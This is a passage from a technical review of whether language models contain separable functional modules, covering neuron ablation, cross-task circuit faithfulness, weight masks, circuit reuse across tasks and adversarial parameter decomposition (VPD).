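Much of the damage comes from the method of removal. Replacing a neuron's activation with its value on the alternative prompt removes information and also supplies evidence for the wrong answer. When Han and colleagues replaced activations in Qwen2.5-32B with their averages instead, the loss on other tasks in the same domain fell from 19.6 to 6.2 points for language, from 32.9 to 8.0 for formal reasoning and from 14.9 to 1.8 for physical reasoning. The side effects on other domains were only 0.6 points, so the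 removals remained selective. But the model can evidently do most physical reasoning without these neurons, since removing them lowers its score by only 1.8 points.

The alternative prompt could also make the main experiment miss a dependence of reasoning on language. Like the Colosseum and Louvre prompts, the two prompts in a physical reasoning pair usually share their grammar, so the swap barely affects neurons that track grammar, even if the model needs them to read the question. Setting the neurons to zero avoids this problem. In Qwen2.5-32B, zeroing the language neurons lowered performance in the other domains by only 0.7 points, compared with 8.5 for language. The objection therefore seems to fail for the top 0.1% of neurons, at least in the one model that Han and colleagues tested this way.

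They also tried zeroing far more neurons, the top 5% for one domain, and then asked the same model how leaving a rubber band in a hot car would change it. Without the language neurons, the model made grammatical errors but got the physics right. Without the physical reasoning neurons, it wrote correct English but reached wrong conclusions. This is what a double dissociation should look like, though one answer to one question can't establish much.

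None of these experiments tests whether one domain's neurons are sufficient on their own. Han and colleagues never run a model with only those neurons intact, and they leave all the attention heads intact. A late-layer neuron that contributes to the model's answer about whether an object floats must receive information about the object from elsewhere in the model, and the attention heads that carry this information may serve every domain.

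Han and colleagues don't test insensitivity either. That would require removing the neurons for one domain and checking whether those for another still contribute the same amount, or at least measuring the interaction between the two sets. Their account gives some reason to expect dependence, because only the language neurons are substantially present in the early layers, and they suggest that these neurons parse the text for the reasoning neurons in later layers. If so, reasoning depends on language, though language may be fairly independent of reasoning. Removing the language neurons has only small side effects, which is evidence against a strong dependence of this kind. But the language tasks mostly test agreement and word forms, and a model can often understand a question without getting those right.

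### Circuits that can or cannot do each other's tasks

Other researchers have tested sufficiency by asking whether the circuit for one task can perform another. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) compared five tasks that concern the form of language, such as agreement, with five that use language for something else, such as naming a capital city or keeping track of which object is in which box. They studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each circuit was a set of edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. For each task, they took the smallest set of top-ranked edges that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance when every other edge carried values from an alternative prompt. These circuits contained 0.7% to 3% of all edges on average.

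If models had a language module, the circuits for the five formal tasks should overlap heavily with each other and hardly at all with the circuits for functional tasks. The median overlap, the number shared divided by the number in either, was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks and 0.11 between a formal task and a functional one. These overlaps are well above chance for circuits of that size, but they are almost the same for all three kinds of pair. Hanna and colleagues conclude that a single network for language "remains elusive".

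The contrast with Han and colleagues, who found over four times as much overlap within domains as across them, is probably partly a matter of how much each team counts. At 1% of neurons, which is closer to the size of these circuits, Han and colleagues' ratio falls to 2.1. Their models were also much larger, and an edge is a different unit from a neuron. (Neurons may not be the right unit either, since a module could occupy directions that run across many of them.)

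Hanna and colleagues did find a separation when they ran each circuit on the other tasks. Formal circuits performed other formal tasks better than functional ones, and functional circuits did better on functional tasks. Two circuits can evidently share few edges and still perform each other's tasks.

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, applied the same test to language and arithmetic in five models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. To see how well the circuit for task B performs task A, they run the model on a prompt for A, keep the normal values on the edges in B's circuit, and give every other edge its value from an alternative prompt for A. The cross-task faithfulness is the average over prompts of

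$$F(A,B)=\frac{m_{A\leftarrow B}-m_{\text{alt}}}{m_{\text{orig}}-m_{\text{alt}}},$$

where $m_{\text{orig}}$ and $m_{\text{alt}}$ are the intact model's scores for the right answer on the two prompts and $m_{A\leftarrow B}$ is its score with only B's circuit working normally. A value of 1 means that B's circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 means that it contributes nothing. Values above 1 can occur because some of the excluded edges work against the right answer. The table gives their results for Qwen3-8B, with circuits that contain 2.5% of the edges.

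| Circuit for | Arithmetic | Subject–verb agreement | Pronoun gender | Category names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.60 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.24 | 1.13 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Pronoun gender | 0.23 | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Category names | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.94 |

The arithmetic circuit is almost useless for language. This seems to be due more to the difference in task than to the difference in vocabulary, and Kisako and colleagues have a better control for vocabulary than Han and colleagues. They also posed the sums in words, with answers in words. The circuit for sums in digits scored 0.53 on these, nearly as high as the 0.57 scored by the circuit for sums in words. But when the model only had to spell out the same expression without calculating, the arithmetic circuit scored 0.40, compared with 0.98 for the spelling circuit.

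Kisako and colleagues also looked for shared circuits where these seemed most likely to exist, in tasks involving sentences and arithmetic expressions, which both have nested structure. They asked models to find the head word of the smallest phrase in a sentence, and the part of an expression such as 6 + 2 * 5 that has to be calculated first. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for expressions scored 0.14 on sentences and the circuit for sentences scored 0.18 on expressions, while each scored above 0.5 on its own task. The model apparently has no single parser for both.

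The pattern is less clear in the first column of the table, where the three language circuits recover between 0.23 and 0.29 of the model's performance on arithmetic, or 38% to 48% of what the arithmetic circuit recovers. Llama-3.1-8B shows a similar asymmetry, with values from 0.17 to 0.34, but Gemma-2-2B hardly does (0.02 to 0.09). Arithmetic may rely on some of the components used for language, or any circuit of this size may include a few major routes from input to output that carry part of the answer to a sum. Testing random circuits of the same size would help decide between these explanations.

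The language tasks don't form a single module either. The circuit for category names scores 0.07 and 0.08 on the two agreement tasks, hardly better than the arithmetic circuit. Kisako and colleagues describe language and arithmetic as largely dissociated, which is fair for arithmetic circuits on language tasks, but some language circuits do about as poorly on other language tasks.

These scores come closer to testing sufficiency than anything in Han and colleagues' study, but the edges outside the circuit carry values from another sum. Those values still indicate that a number should come next, so the circuit only has to supply whatever distinguishes the two sums. Kisako and colleagues suspect that a few heavily used edges support several tasks at once, so a low overlap need not mean that two mechanisms are independent. Li and Subramani's removal experiments give some support to this suspicion,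 because they found much less separation between tasks.

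## The view that different functions share the same machinery

Different functions may come to share machinery during training, even though sharing can cause interference. A weight used for two tasks is trained on examples of both. A language model uses the same token vectors and output layer for every task, and ordinary training doesn't penalise a part for having several uses. If these factors outweigh interference, most of a network is general-purpose machinery, and a part may look like a module only because researchers have tested it on too few tasks.

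### Learned masks on small networks

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber objected that clusters of strongly connected neurons need not correspond to functions. They also thought neurons were the wrong unit, since two functions can use the same neuron but different weights. So they looked for the individual weights each function needs, using masks like those Lepori and colleagues trained three years later.

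The network first learns the whole task, and its weights then stay frozen. Each weight gets a score $l_i$, which sets the probability of keeping that weight (0.9 at the start). At every step the method draws a 1 or a 0 for each weight according to these probabilities, deletes the weights that drew 0, and runs the remaining network on examples of one sub-task. It then adjusts the scores to reduce

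$$L_{\text{sub-task}} + \alpha \sum_i l_i .$$

The first term is the error on the sub-task. The second pushes every score down, so a weight stays in the mask only if it reduces the error enough to offset that push. The final mask keeps the weights whose probability is above one half. If $\alpha$ is too small, the mask keeps weights the sub-task doesn't need, which exaggerates sharing, and if $\alpha$ is too large, the mask removes weights the sub-task needs. Csordás and colleagues raised $\alpha$ until a mask for the whole task began to hurt performance, then lowered it slightly.

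They used the masks to test whether different functions use different weights, and whether a network that performs the same function twice uses the same weights both times. For the first question, they trained networks to add or multiply two numbers (keeping only the last two digits of the answer), with a signal specifying which operation to perform. For the second, the networks computed two separate sums, $a+b$ and $c+d$, each with its own inputs and outputs. The table shows the effect of deleting the weights that a mask had kept. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which applies the same weights over several steps.

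| Network | Weights deleted | Accuracy on that function | Accuracy on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | addition | 13% | 69% |
| Feed-forward | multiplication | 17% | 20% |
| LSTM | addition | 2% | 6% |
| LSTM | multiplication | 2% | 1% |
| Feed-forward | first sum | 20% | 94% |
| Feed-forward | second sum | 21% | 92% |
| LSTM | first sum | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM | second sum | 2% | 99% |

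This is nearly the opposite of a sensible design. Although addition and multiplication are different functions, deleting the weights for one badly damages the other. Multiplication uses 3.8 times as many weights as addition, which may explain some of the damage in the feed-forward network, but in the LSTM, deleting the weights for either operation almost completely destroys performance on the other. For the two sums, the networks learned the same function twice, in almost separate sets of weights.

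Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where a function's inputs and outputs are than on what the function does. To reuse one adder for both sums, a network would have to bring $c$ and $d$ to it in the same form as $a$ and $b$, then send the answer somewhere else. The weights that move the numbers also transform them, and a second adder is apparently easier to learn. The method can detect sharing when it exists. When they copied one sum's input and output weights over the other's, so that both sums entered and left the hidden layers in the same form, the masks for the two sums overlapped almost completely in those layers.

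Other experiments also found little reuse. Csordás and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits whose pixels had been shuffled, with a different fixed shuffle for each new task. A new first layer could have undone each shuffle, allowing the network to reuse the rest of its layers, but fewer than 20% of the weights were shared as long as unused ones remained. They also trained networks to translate commands such as "jump twice" into moves, then trained a mask on examples in which "jump" appeared only by itself. In the LSTM, this mask deleted almost half of the output weights for jumping, and the remaining network did poorly on commands that combine "jump" with other words. The network had evidently learned separate weights for particular combinations instead of one rule for all of them.

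Sharing was also limited in image classifiers, which researchers had expected to rely heavily on shared features. When Csordás and colleagues trained masks on CIFAR-10 with one class left out, a simple convolutional network's accuracy on that class fell by 40% to 60%. Accuracy on the other classes changed little, so some weights serve a single class. Sharing also depends on a network's size, because networks with little spare capacity share more.

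This early work therefore only partly supports the shared-machinery view. Its finding about inputs and outputs is the most relevant to language models. All of a language model's tasks use the same inputs and outputs, so if the pattern carries over, even unrelated tasks should share a good deal of machinery.

### Training on separable tasks

A network might also fail to separate functions that have nothing in common, not even inputs. Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023), in *Neural Sculpting*, tested this with a task on four input bits and four output bits. The first two outputs depend only on the first two inputs, and the last two outputs only on the last two inputs, so two networks side by side could solve it. They measured how strongly a trained network connects input $i$ to output $j$ by multiplying the sizes of the weights along each path between them and adding up the paths:

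$$\pi(i,j)=\sum_{p\,:\,i\to j}\;\prod_{w\in p}|w| .$$

If the network has learned the structure of the task, $\pi$ should be much smaller between the halves than within them. It was significantly smaller in networks with one hidden layer. In networks with two or three hidden layers, the experiments did not show a significant difference for both halves at any of the three widths tested.

These comparisons call for caution because each involves only four values per group, so the test could easily miss a modest difference. The formula also ignores signs, so paths of strength 2 and −2 count as 4 even if their effects cancel. The networks had learned the task perfectly, so changing one of the first two inputs can't have flipped either of the last two outputs. The halves were independent in what they computed, but their wiring was mixed, which would make it hard to find or remove one of them.

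In a second task, all 16 outputs depended on the same three intermediate results, which fed two further ones. A network with hidden layers of three and two neurons can learn this task, but wider networks spread the computation over nearly all their neurons.

Pruning changed both results. Patil and colleagues trained a network, deleted the small percentage of weights closest to zero, retrained it, and repeated this until it could no longer match its original accuracy. They then returned to the last version that matched it and continued in smaller steps. This method separated the two halves of the first task. On the second task, it usually found the two later bottleneck neurons but not the three earlier ones, which need dense connections. It found both groups when they first removed whole neurons, starting with those whose removal would change the error least, and then removed weights.

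These small networks could have had the matching structure, but ordinary training didn't produce it. This also affects how to interpret the clusters that Filan, Hod and colleagues found, because they pruned their networks before measuring them. Pruning can't be the whole explanation, though, since networks that learned nothing from the same pruned training were no more clustered than their shuffled versions.

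### Recurring parts and specific parts

The most direct evidence from language models comes from Li and Subramani. They studied five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters: Qwen3-4B and two versions each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B. The six tasks were two-digit addition, logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", the IOI task, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object in a passage (CopyColors), and two sets of multiple-choice science questions (ARC Easy and ARC Challenge).

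They scored every unit with two attribution methods. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) averages the gradient over several points, here five. RelP (relevance patching) uses a single backward pass that treats the attention weights and the rescaling of the residual stream as constants. They ran each method once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the units and once with individual MLP neurons.

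The 10% of units with the highest scores on example $i$ form that example's circuit, $C_i$. The task's circuit $S_P$ contains the units that appear in at least a share $P$ of 1,000 such circuits. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

$$\mathrm{Reuse@}P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_P\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

An example's circuit in Gemma 2 2B has 24 components. If 21 of them are also in the task's circuit, reuse for that example is 87.5%. With $P$ at 50%, as in the main results, chance reuse is essentially zero. If components were picked at random, each would appear in about a tenth of the examples' circuits, and almost none would appear in half of them.

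High reuse doesn't mean that the circuit matters, so Li and Subramani also set it to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. Necessity is the damage beyond what removing a matched random set $R$ causes, as a share of the intact model's accuracy:

$$\text{necessity}=\frac{\mathrm{acc}(R)-\mathrm{acc}(S_P)}{\mathrm{acc}(\varnothing)} .$$

The table also gives the specificity gap, which is the accuracy a task loses without its own circuit minus the average accuracy it loses without another task's circuit.

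| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap, zero ablation | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Specificity gap, mean ablation | 1.6 points | 6.9 points | 36.1 points | 30.7 points |

The same components recur across a task's examples, but removing another task's components does almost as much harm as removing the task's own. Even the average gap of 5.4 points for RelP comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where the gap is about 13 points. In the other three models it is between −1.0 and 1.1. With neurons, a task depends far more on its own circuit than on those of other tasks, but very few neurons recur across its examples. Two tasks differ from these averages. Removing the neuron circuit for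 IOI leaves accuracy on IOI unchanged, and the circuits for logical expressions have low necessity with either kind of unit.

The same contrast appears in how much the circuits for two tasks overlap. Component circuits found with EAP-IG have an average overlap (Jaccard index) of 0.56, whereas neuron circuits hardly overlap except between the two sets of science questions.

The size of the circuits makes the component result less surprising. MLP blocks are few, large and usually important, so a circuit with 10% of a model's components can include most of them. In Gemma 2 2B, an example's EAP-IG circuit contains on average between 20 and 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, depending on the task, so these circuits have to overlap. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuit for addition contains all 28 MLP blocks. Removing that circuit would probably ruin the model's performance on any task, and there are no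 MLP blocks outside it to remove as a matched control. A gap near zero at this size may show only that a model can't work without most of its MLP blocks.

Li and Subramani avoid some of this problem with a stricter experiment. They kept only the components that appeared in every example's circuit, then divided each pair of task circuits into a shared core and the components exclusive to each task. Removing the shared core did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the components exclusive to one task harmed other tasks about as much as that task, or more. This result is better evidence for sharing because it concerns the components that should have been specific to one task. They suggest that these components are either noise from the attribution method or relevant to the task but unable to support it alone.

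Addition was the exception. Removing the components exclusive to addition reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. Kisako and colleagues, using a different test, also found that arithmetic was the easiest function to separate.

### What the shared components do

Li and Subramani found that all six EAP-IG circuits in Llama-3.2-3B share 17 components, of which 14 are MLP blocks and three are attention heads. If each circuit's MLP blocks were chosen at random from the model's 28, only about three would appear in all six. The attention heads are shared much less, since each circuit contains roughly 30 to 45 of them.

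One of the three heads, in layer 4, puts 76% of its attention on the marker that begins every text and 10% on the body of the prompt. Researchers call such a head an attention sink, and it may do little with most inputs. The second, in layer 15, puts 74% of its attention on the body of the prompt and finds the important tokens in several tasks. It puts 34% on the digits in addition, 47% on the true and false values in logical expressions, and 47% on the names in IOI. The third, in layer 9, divides its attention between the opening marker and the prompt, and favours the answer labels in multiple-choice questions.

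The 14 MLP blocks probably matter more, but Li and Subramani didn't analyse what the blocks do. They suggest that the blocks store knowledge, turn tokens into a more useful form or adjust information about position. All of these functions would be general-purpose, but the evidence so far shows only that every task needs the blocks. A block with thousands of neurons could equally use different neurons for each task.

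A head that attends to the important tokens in every task could have one general job or a different job in each, so its attention pattern doesn't show what it does. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B short lists of facts about which made-up names were linked, with an instruction to report the first fact or the second. Without changing the written instruction, they added the average difference in activations between the two instructions to the residual stream in an early layer. Both models switched to the other fact on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed.

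Mohapatra and Bassett then changed the facts one at a time and recorded how two later heads responded. When the instruction was to report the first fact, adding the vector raised the second fact's share of the heads' responses by 79 and 97 percentage points in Gemma, and by 69 and 92 in Qwen. So the same heads carried whichever fact the task required. Restoring either head to its earlier output undid less than 2% of the change in the answer, so the heads may mostly pass on a selection that other components have made.

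The effect of one head on another also depended on the task. In versions of the two models with extra training on such puzzles, Mohapatra and Bassett changed an earlier head's output by the same amount in two contexts, one where the fact in question could affect the answer and one where it could not. The later head's mean squared response was larger in the first context, by a factor of 1.40 in Gemma and 1.53 in Qwen. A head whose effect varies like this is sensitive to the rest of the network, even if its role looks specific on a single task.

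### Disagreement between attribution methods

The circuit-finding methods EAP-IG and RelP often produce different circuits for the same task. Their component scores on the same example are weakly correlated (0.36 on average), and the resulting circuits overlap by 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. The component circuits that EAP-IG produces for two different tasks overlap by 0.56, so changing the method can alter a circuit more than changing the task does. An overlap between tasks is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much two circuits for the same task would overlap.

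Some of the disagreement is estimation error. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) computed exact patching effects for every connection in GPT-2 small on the IOI task and found that they varied widely between prompts. Gradient estimates add more error, and the cut-off for including units in a circuit can turn small differences in score into large differences in which units are included.

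Two different circuits can also do the same job. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five models, using rare tokens for some circuits and common tokens for others. The circuits differed in structure, but those found with one kind of token generally worked on the others, which suggests that the models copy rare and common tokens in the same way. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search with tokens of the same frequency also produced different circuits. The tests can detect a real difference, since they did so in small transformers trained to copy after one cue and answer from memory after another.

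Overlap between two tasks' circuits, whether low or high, is weak evidence about whether the tasks share a mechanism. Tasks with high overlap may still use different neurons in the same block. Removing parts and testing one task's circuit on another task are both more informative than comparing lists of parts.

However, low reuse among neurons may not be just noise. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found circuits for individual sentences in a subject–verb agreement task in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. If a model handles different phrasings of a task in different ways, a search for the neurons common to all the phrasings will miss most of the neurons it uses.

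Li and Subramani report a similar case in Gemma 2 2B, using features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few learned patterns. Removing the 256 features common to most IOI examples left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own highest-scoring features made the right name far less likely. They conclude that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from example to example.

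### Specialised parts among shared ones

Small specialised parts could coexist with general-purpose machinery that they all use. The neuron results are consistent with this, as is the finding by Han and colleagues that the top 0.1% of neurons differ largely by domain. Li and Subramani point out that reuse may help a model generalise, because it can apply the same retrieval operation in many contexts.

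The specialised parts are less separate than a gap of 29 points suggests. In Gemma 2 2B, removing a task's own neuron circuit eliminated all of the accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% of it on the three multiple-choice tasks. Removing another task's neuron circuit still eliminated between 26% and 31% of the accuracy on these four tasks, on average. So each task depends most on its own neuron circuit, but the circuits aren't very selective. Circuits of autoencoder features had about a tenth as many units and gave almost the same result, with an average gap of 28.3% of baseline accuracy compared with 29.7% for neurons.

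The separation shrinks as the circuits grow, as it did with Han and colleagues' neurons. When each example's circuit contained 30% of the neurons instead of 10%, the average gap fell to 18.1 points with EAP-IG and 14.8 with RelP. Some neurons may also be general-purpose. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes a small set that stays highly active across tasks, although high activity alone doesn't show that the tasks depend on them.

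The hospital comparison also supports much of the case against independence, because even a department with specialised staff stops working without electricity. Similarly, a neuron for addition can't add anything by itself if it depends on MLP blocks that every task uses. Removing the neuron may be fairly safe, but changing those blocks is not. Li and Subramani warn that methods for correcting a stored fact face this problem when they alter weight matrices that support many other behaviours.

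Larger models may have more room for specialized neurons. Li and Subramani's largest model has 4 billion parameters and Han and colleagues' smallest has 24 billion, so model size could explain some of the disagreement between their results. But the two teams also used different tasks and different ways of removing neurons, and neither study isolates the effect of size.

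## The view that the separate parts are pieces of the weights

Engineers lay out neurons, attention heads and MLP blocks before training, and a network's separate computations, if it has any, need not follow those boundaries. Some researchers, many of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, therefore divide up the weights instead. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) assume that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input, because otherwise nobody could separate them. Researchers should then be able to find the weights the network needs for each input, and weights it needs together on many inputs may belong to the same mechanism.

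Splitting the weights into pieces can reveal separate parts in a layer even when none of its neurons is separate. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) studied a toy network that has 50 neurons but must compute 100 simple functions, one for each of its inputs. The network spreads each function over several neurons, and each neuron serves several functions, so removing neurons can't separate the functions. Bushnaq and colleagues nevertheless split the weights leading into the neurons into 100 pieces, one for each function. The weights leading out of the neurons yielded 50 pieces that were in use together whatever the input, which suggests that the same layer also contains a single shared mechanism.

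The pieces are rank-one matrices, the simplest kind. A weight matrix $W$ turns an input vector $x$ into an output vector $Wx$. A rank-one matrix $uv^\top$ measures how far $x$ points along one direction, $v$, and outputs that multiple of another direction, $u$:

$$(uv^\top)x = (v^\top x)\,u .$$

Both directions can mix any number of neurons, so a single piece can run across several attention heads.

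Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices in infinitely many ways. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) recount in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that earlier researchers used singular value decomposition, a standard technique from linear algebra. This technique produces pieces at right angles to each other, and never more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. That is too few for another toy model, which packs five features into two dimensions. The newer methods allow more pieces than dimensions and choose among the possible splits by how each piece affects the network's output.

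### From attributions to adversaries

Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, used pieces that each had as many weights as the whole network. For each input, it estimated from gradients which pieces mattered most, kept a fixed number of them, and trained those to reproduce the output. It largely separated the mechanisms of toy networks, but Apollo Research, which published it, reported that it needed a lot of tuning and still mixed some mechanisms together. The stochastic version of June 2025 used rank-one pieces, and removed pieces at random instead of estimating their importance from gradients. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Riggs, 2025) extended it to small transformers. On language models, random removal was too lenient a test, because a deliberate search could find ways of removing supposedly unneeded pieces that made the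 output worse than random guessing. Bushnaq and colleagues' adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD, 2026) makes that search part of the training.

### How VPD divides a network

VPD writes each weight matrix $W^l$ as a sum of rank-one subcomponents and a remainder:

$$W^l=\sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c^l\,(v_c^l)^\top+\Delta^l .$$

The remainder $\Delta^l$ is whatever the subcomponents leave out, so the subcomponents and the remainder always add up to the original matrix. Training keeps the model's own weights fixed and adjusts only the directions $u$ and $v$ and a second network, which predicts how much each subcomponent matters at each token.

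These predictions are the causal importance values, $g\in[0,1]$. A value of 1 means that the subcomponent is needed at that token, and 0 means that removing it, partly or wholly, should leave the output unchanged. The remainder always has an importance of 0, so useful computation can't be hidden there. The second network is a transformer that is larger than the model Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, with twice as many layers.

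The importance values determine how far VPD may turn each subcomponent down. Each one gets a mask

$$m = g+(1-g)\,r,\qquad r\in[0,1],$$

and the masked matrix is $\sum_c m_c\,u_c v_c^\top + m_\Delta\Delta$. If $g=1$, the mask has to be 1 and the subcomponent stays fully on. If $g=0$, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1, and if $g=0.4$, any value from 0.4 to 1.

Two losses compare the masked model with the original. Let $R(r)$ be the average divergence between the two models' predictions over a batch of $B$ texts:

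$$R(r)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x_b\mid W)\,\|\,f(x_b\mid W'(r))\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they part. The stochastic loss uses random values of $r$, and the adversarial loss uses the worst values that a search can find:

$$L_{\text{stoch}}=R(r),\; r\sim U(0,1);\qquad L_{\text{adv}}=\max_r R(r).$$

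The search changes the masks by gradient ascent to increase the divergence. VPD takes three ascent steps for each training step and carries the damaging masks over to the next batch.

These two losses alone would let the second network call everything important, so another loss charges for importance. With $T$ tokens in each text, it is

$$L_{\text{imp}}=\frac{1}{BT}\sum_{b,t,l,c}\big(g^l_{b,t,c}\big)^p .$$

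The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the sum closer to a simple count of the subcomponents in use.

A fourth loss discourages subcomponents that do several jobs:

$$L_{\text{freq}}=\frac{1}{BT}\sum_{b,t,l,c}\big(g^l_{b,t,c}\big)^p\,\log_2\Big(1+\sum_{b',t'}\big(g^l_{b',t',c}\big)^p\Big).$$

Suppose one subcomponent does two unrelated jobs, each at 50 tokens in a batch. Splitting it into two specialised subcomponents doesn't change the importance loss, because the total is 100 uses either way. But the split reduces the fourth loss, before dividing by $BT$, from 100 × log₂ 101, or about 666, to 2 × 50 × log₂ 51, or about 567.

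The last loss keeps the remainder small. It averages the squared entries of the remainders over all $N$ weights that the method decomposes:

$$L_\Delta=\frac1N\sum_l\sum_{i,j}\big(\Delta^l_{ij}\big)^2 .$$

Training minimises a weighted sum of the five:

$$L=\beta_1L_{\text{adv}}+\beta_2L_{\text{stoch}}+\beta_3L_{\text{imp}}+\beta_4L_{\text{freq}}+\beta_5L_\Delta .$$

Bushnaq and colleagues aren't confident that these are the best choices. They describe the complexity penalties as stand-ins for a proper measure of how simple a computation is, which nobody has yet.

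### Every combination of unneeded parts

The two comparison losses both serve one criterion. Let $N(x)$ be the set of parts that the model needs on input $x$. Then every set $S$ that contains $N(x)$ must reproduce the output:

$$f\Big(x\,\Big|\,\sum_{c\in S}\theta_c\Big)\approx f(x\mid W)\quad\text{for every } S\supseteq N(x),$$

where $\theta_c$ is the weights of part $c$. Most circuit research tests a single set, the one that contains the circuit and nothing else.

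The difference appears when two parts cancel, for example when part A raises an output by 5 and part B lowers it by 5.

| Parts left in | Combined push | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | none |
| neither | 0 | none |
| A only | +5 | 5 up |
| B only | −5 | 5 down |

Removing both A and B changes nothing, so a test that removes all the supposedly unneeded parts at once would classify them as unneeded. Under the all-subsets criterion, both count as needed, because removing either one alone changes the output by 5. Halving A alone also reveals the problem, because it lowers the output by 2.5. If harm is the size of the change in output, the interaction between A and B is 0 − 5 − 5 = −10.

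The all-subsets criterion also rules out a kind of decomposition that has nothing to do with how the network works. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine inventing a new part for every text in the training data, chosen so that this part alone gives the right output on that text, and then adding one more part so that all the parts sum to the network's weights. Each text then needs only one part, and removing all the others at once does no harm. This decomposition fails the criterion because the part for one text would disrupt the output on another if it stayed switched on while other parts were removed.

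If a decomposition passed perfectly, the needed parts would be sufficient for the output, and the output would be insensitive to changes in everything else. The parts would also be selective, because removing one would harm only the inputs that need it. But the criterion never involves removing a needed part, so it doesn't test whether the needed parts depend on each other. For example, each could depend on the output of the one before it.

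### What happened in a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD on a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters that they had trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. They divided its 24 internal weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. At the end, 9,972 of these were still alive, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. On average, the model used 205 of the live subcomponents per token, or 2.1%.

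The next table shows the model's loss with different masks, all without the remainder. The last column shows how much of the original training it took to reach the same loss.

| What stays on | Loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random allowed masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
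| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

A rise from 2.71 to 2.94 means that the probability of the correct next token typically falls by about a fifth. Late in training, even a small improvement takes a lot of computation, so the subcomponents that the model supposedly needs do only as well as the model did 12% of the way through training.

The unneeded subcomponents also seem to contribute something to the network's performance. The loss is 2.84 when random masks leave about half of each one in place, and 2.94 when they are removed completely. If they contributed nothing, the two losses would be equal. Part of the gap may come from the training, which rewarded good results under random masks but not under complete removal.

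The deliberate search did much more damage. After 20 steps, the divergence from the original model was 0.83, and the model still produced partly sensible text. The divergence rose to 25.3 after 160 steps and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary equal probability would diverge by at most 10.8. At 160 steps, the masked model is therefore further from the original than this uniform model would be, even though the search can't turn down any subcomponent with an importance of 1.

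### Why complete robustness isn't the goal

Bushnaq and colleagues would like a decomposition to be more robust than this, but they don't want it to withstand every possible removal. When a network packs many mechanisms into few dimensions, the unused ones always interfere by adding a little noise, which is harmless as long as its positive and negative parts roughly cancel.

Suppose that 10,000 unused parts each shift an output by 0.01, half of them up and half down. Together they have no effect, and removing a random half of them typically shifts the output by about 0.5. But a search could find exactly the 5,000 that push down, and removing those would shift the output up by 50. Requiring robustness to every possible removal would therefore mean counting all 10,000 parts as needed, which would make a short description of what the network does impossible.

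Bushnaq and colleagues require the search to use the same settings for all 128 texts in a test batch, so that it looks for systematic faults instead. This is closer to what a user would do, since someone who removes a model's knowledge of biology will remove the same parts on every text. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a decomposition is robust enough if nobody is likely to come across a removal that breaks it, but they admit that they have no fully satisfying answer.

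The argument from noise is sound, but it doesn't clearly explain the result at 160 steps. The search had already found one group of settings that ruined the predictions across a whole batch. But it could adjust almost 39,000 subcomponents to fit about 65,000 tokens, so it may have exploited noise peculiar to those texts. Testing the same settings on new texts would help to distinguish noise from a systematic fault.

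The figures support approximate independence under typical removals, but not under every removal. Randomly turning down the other 98% of the live subcomponents raises the loss by only 0.13, but some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents matter a great deal.

### How small circuits can mislead

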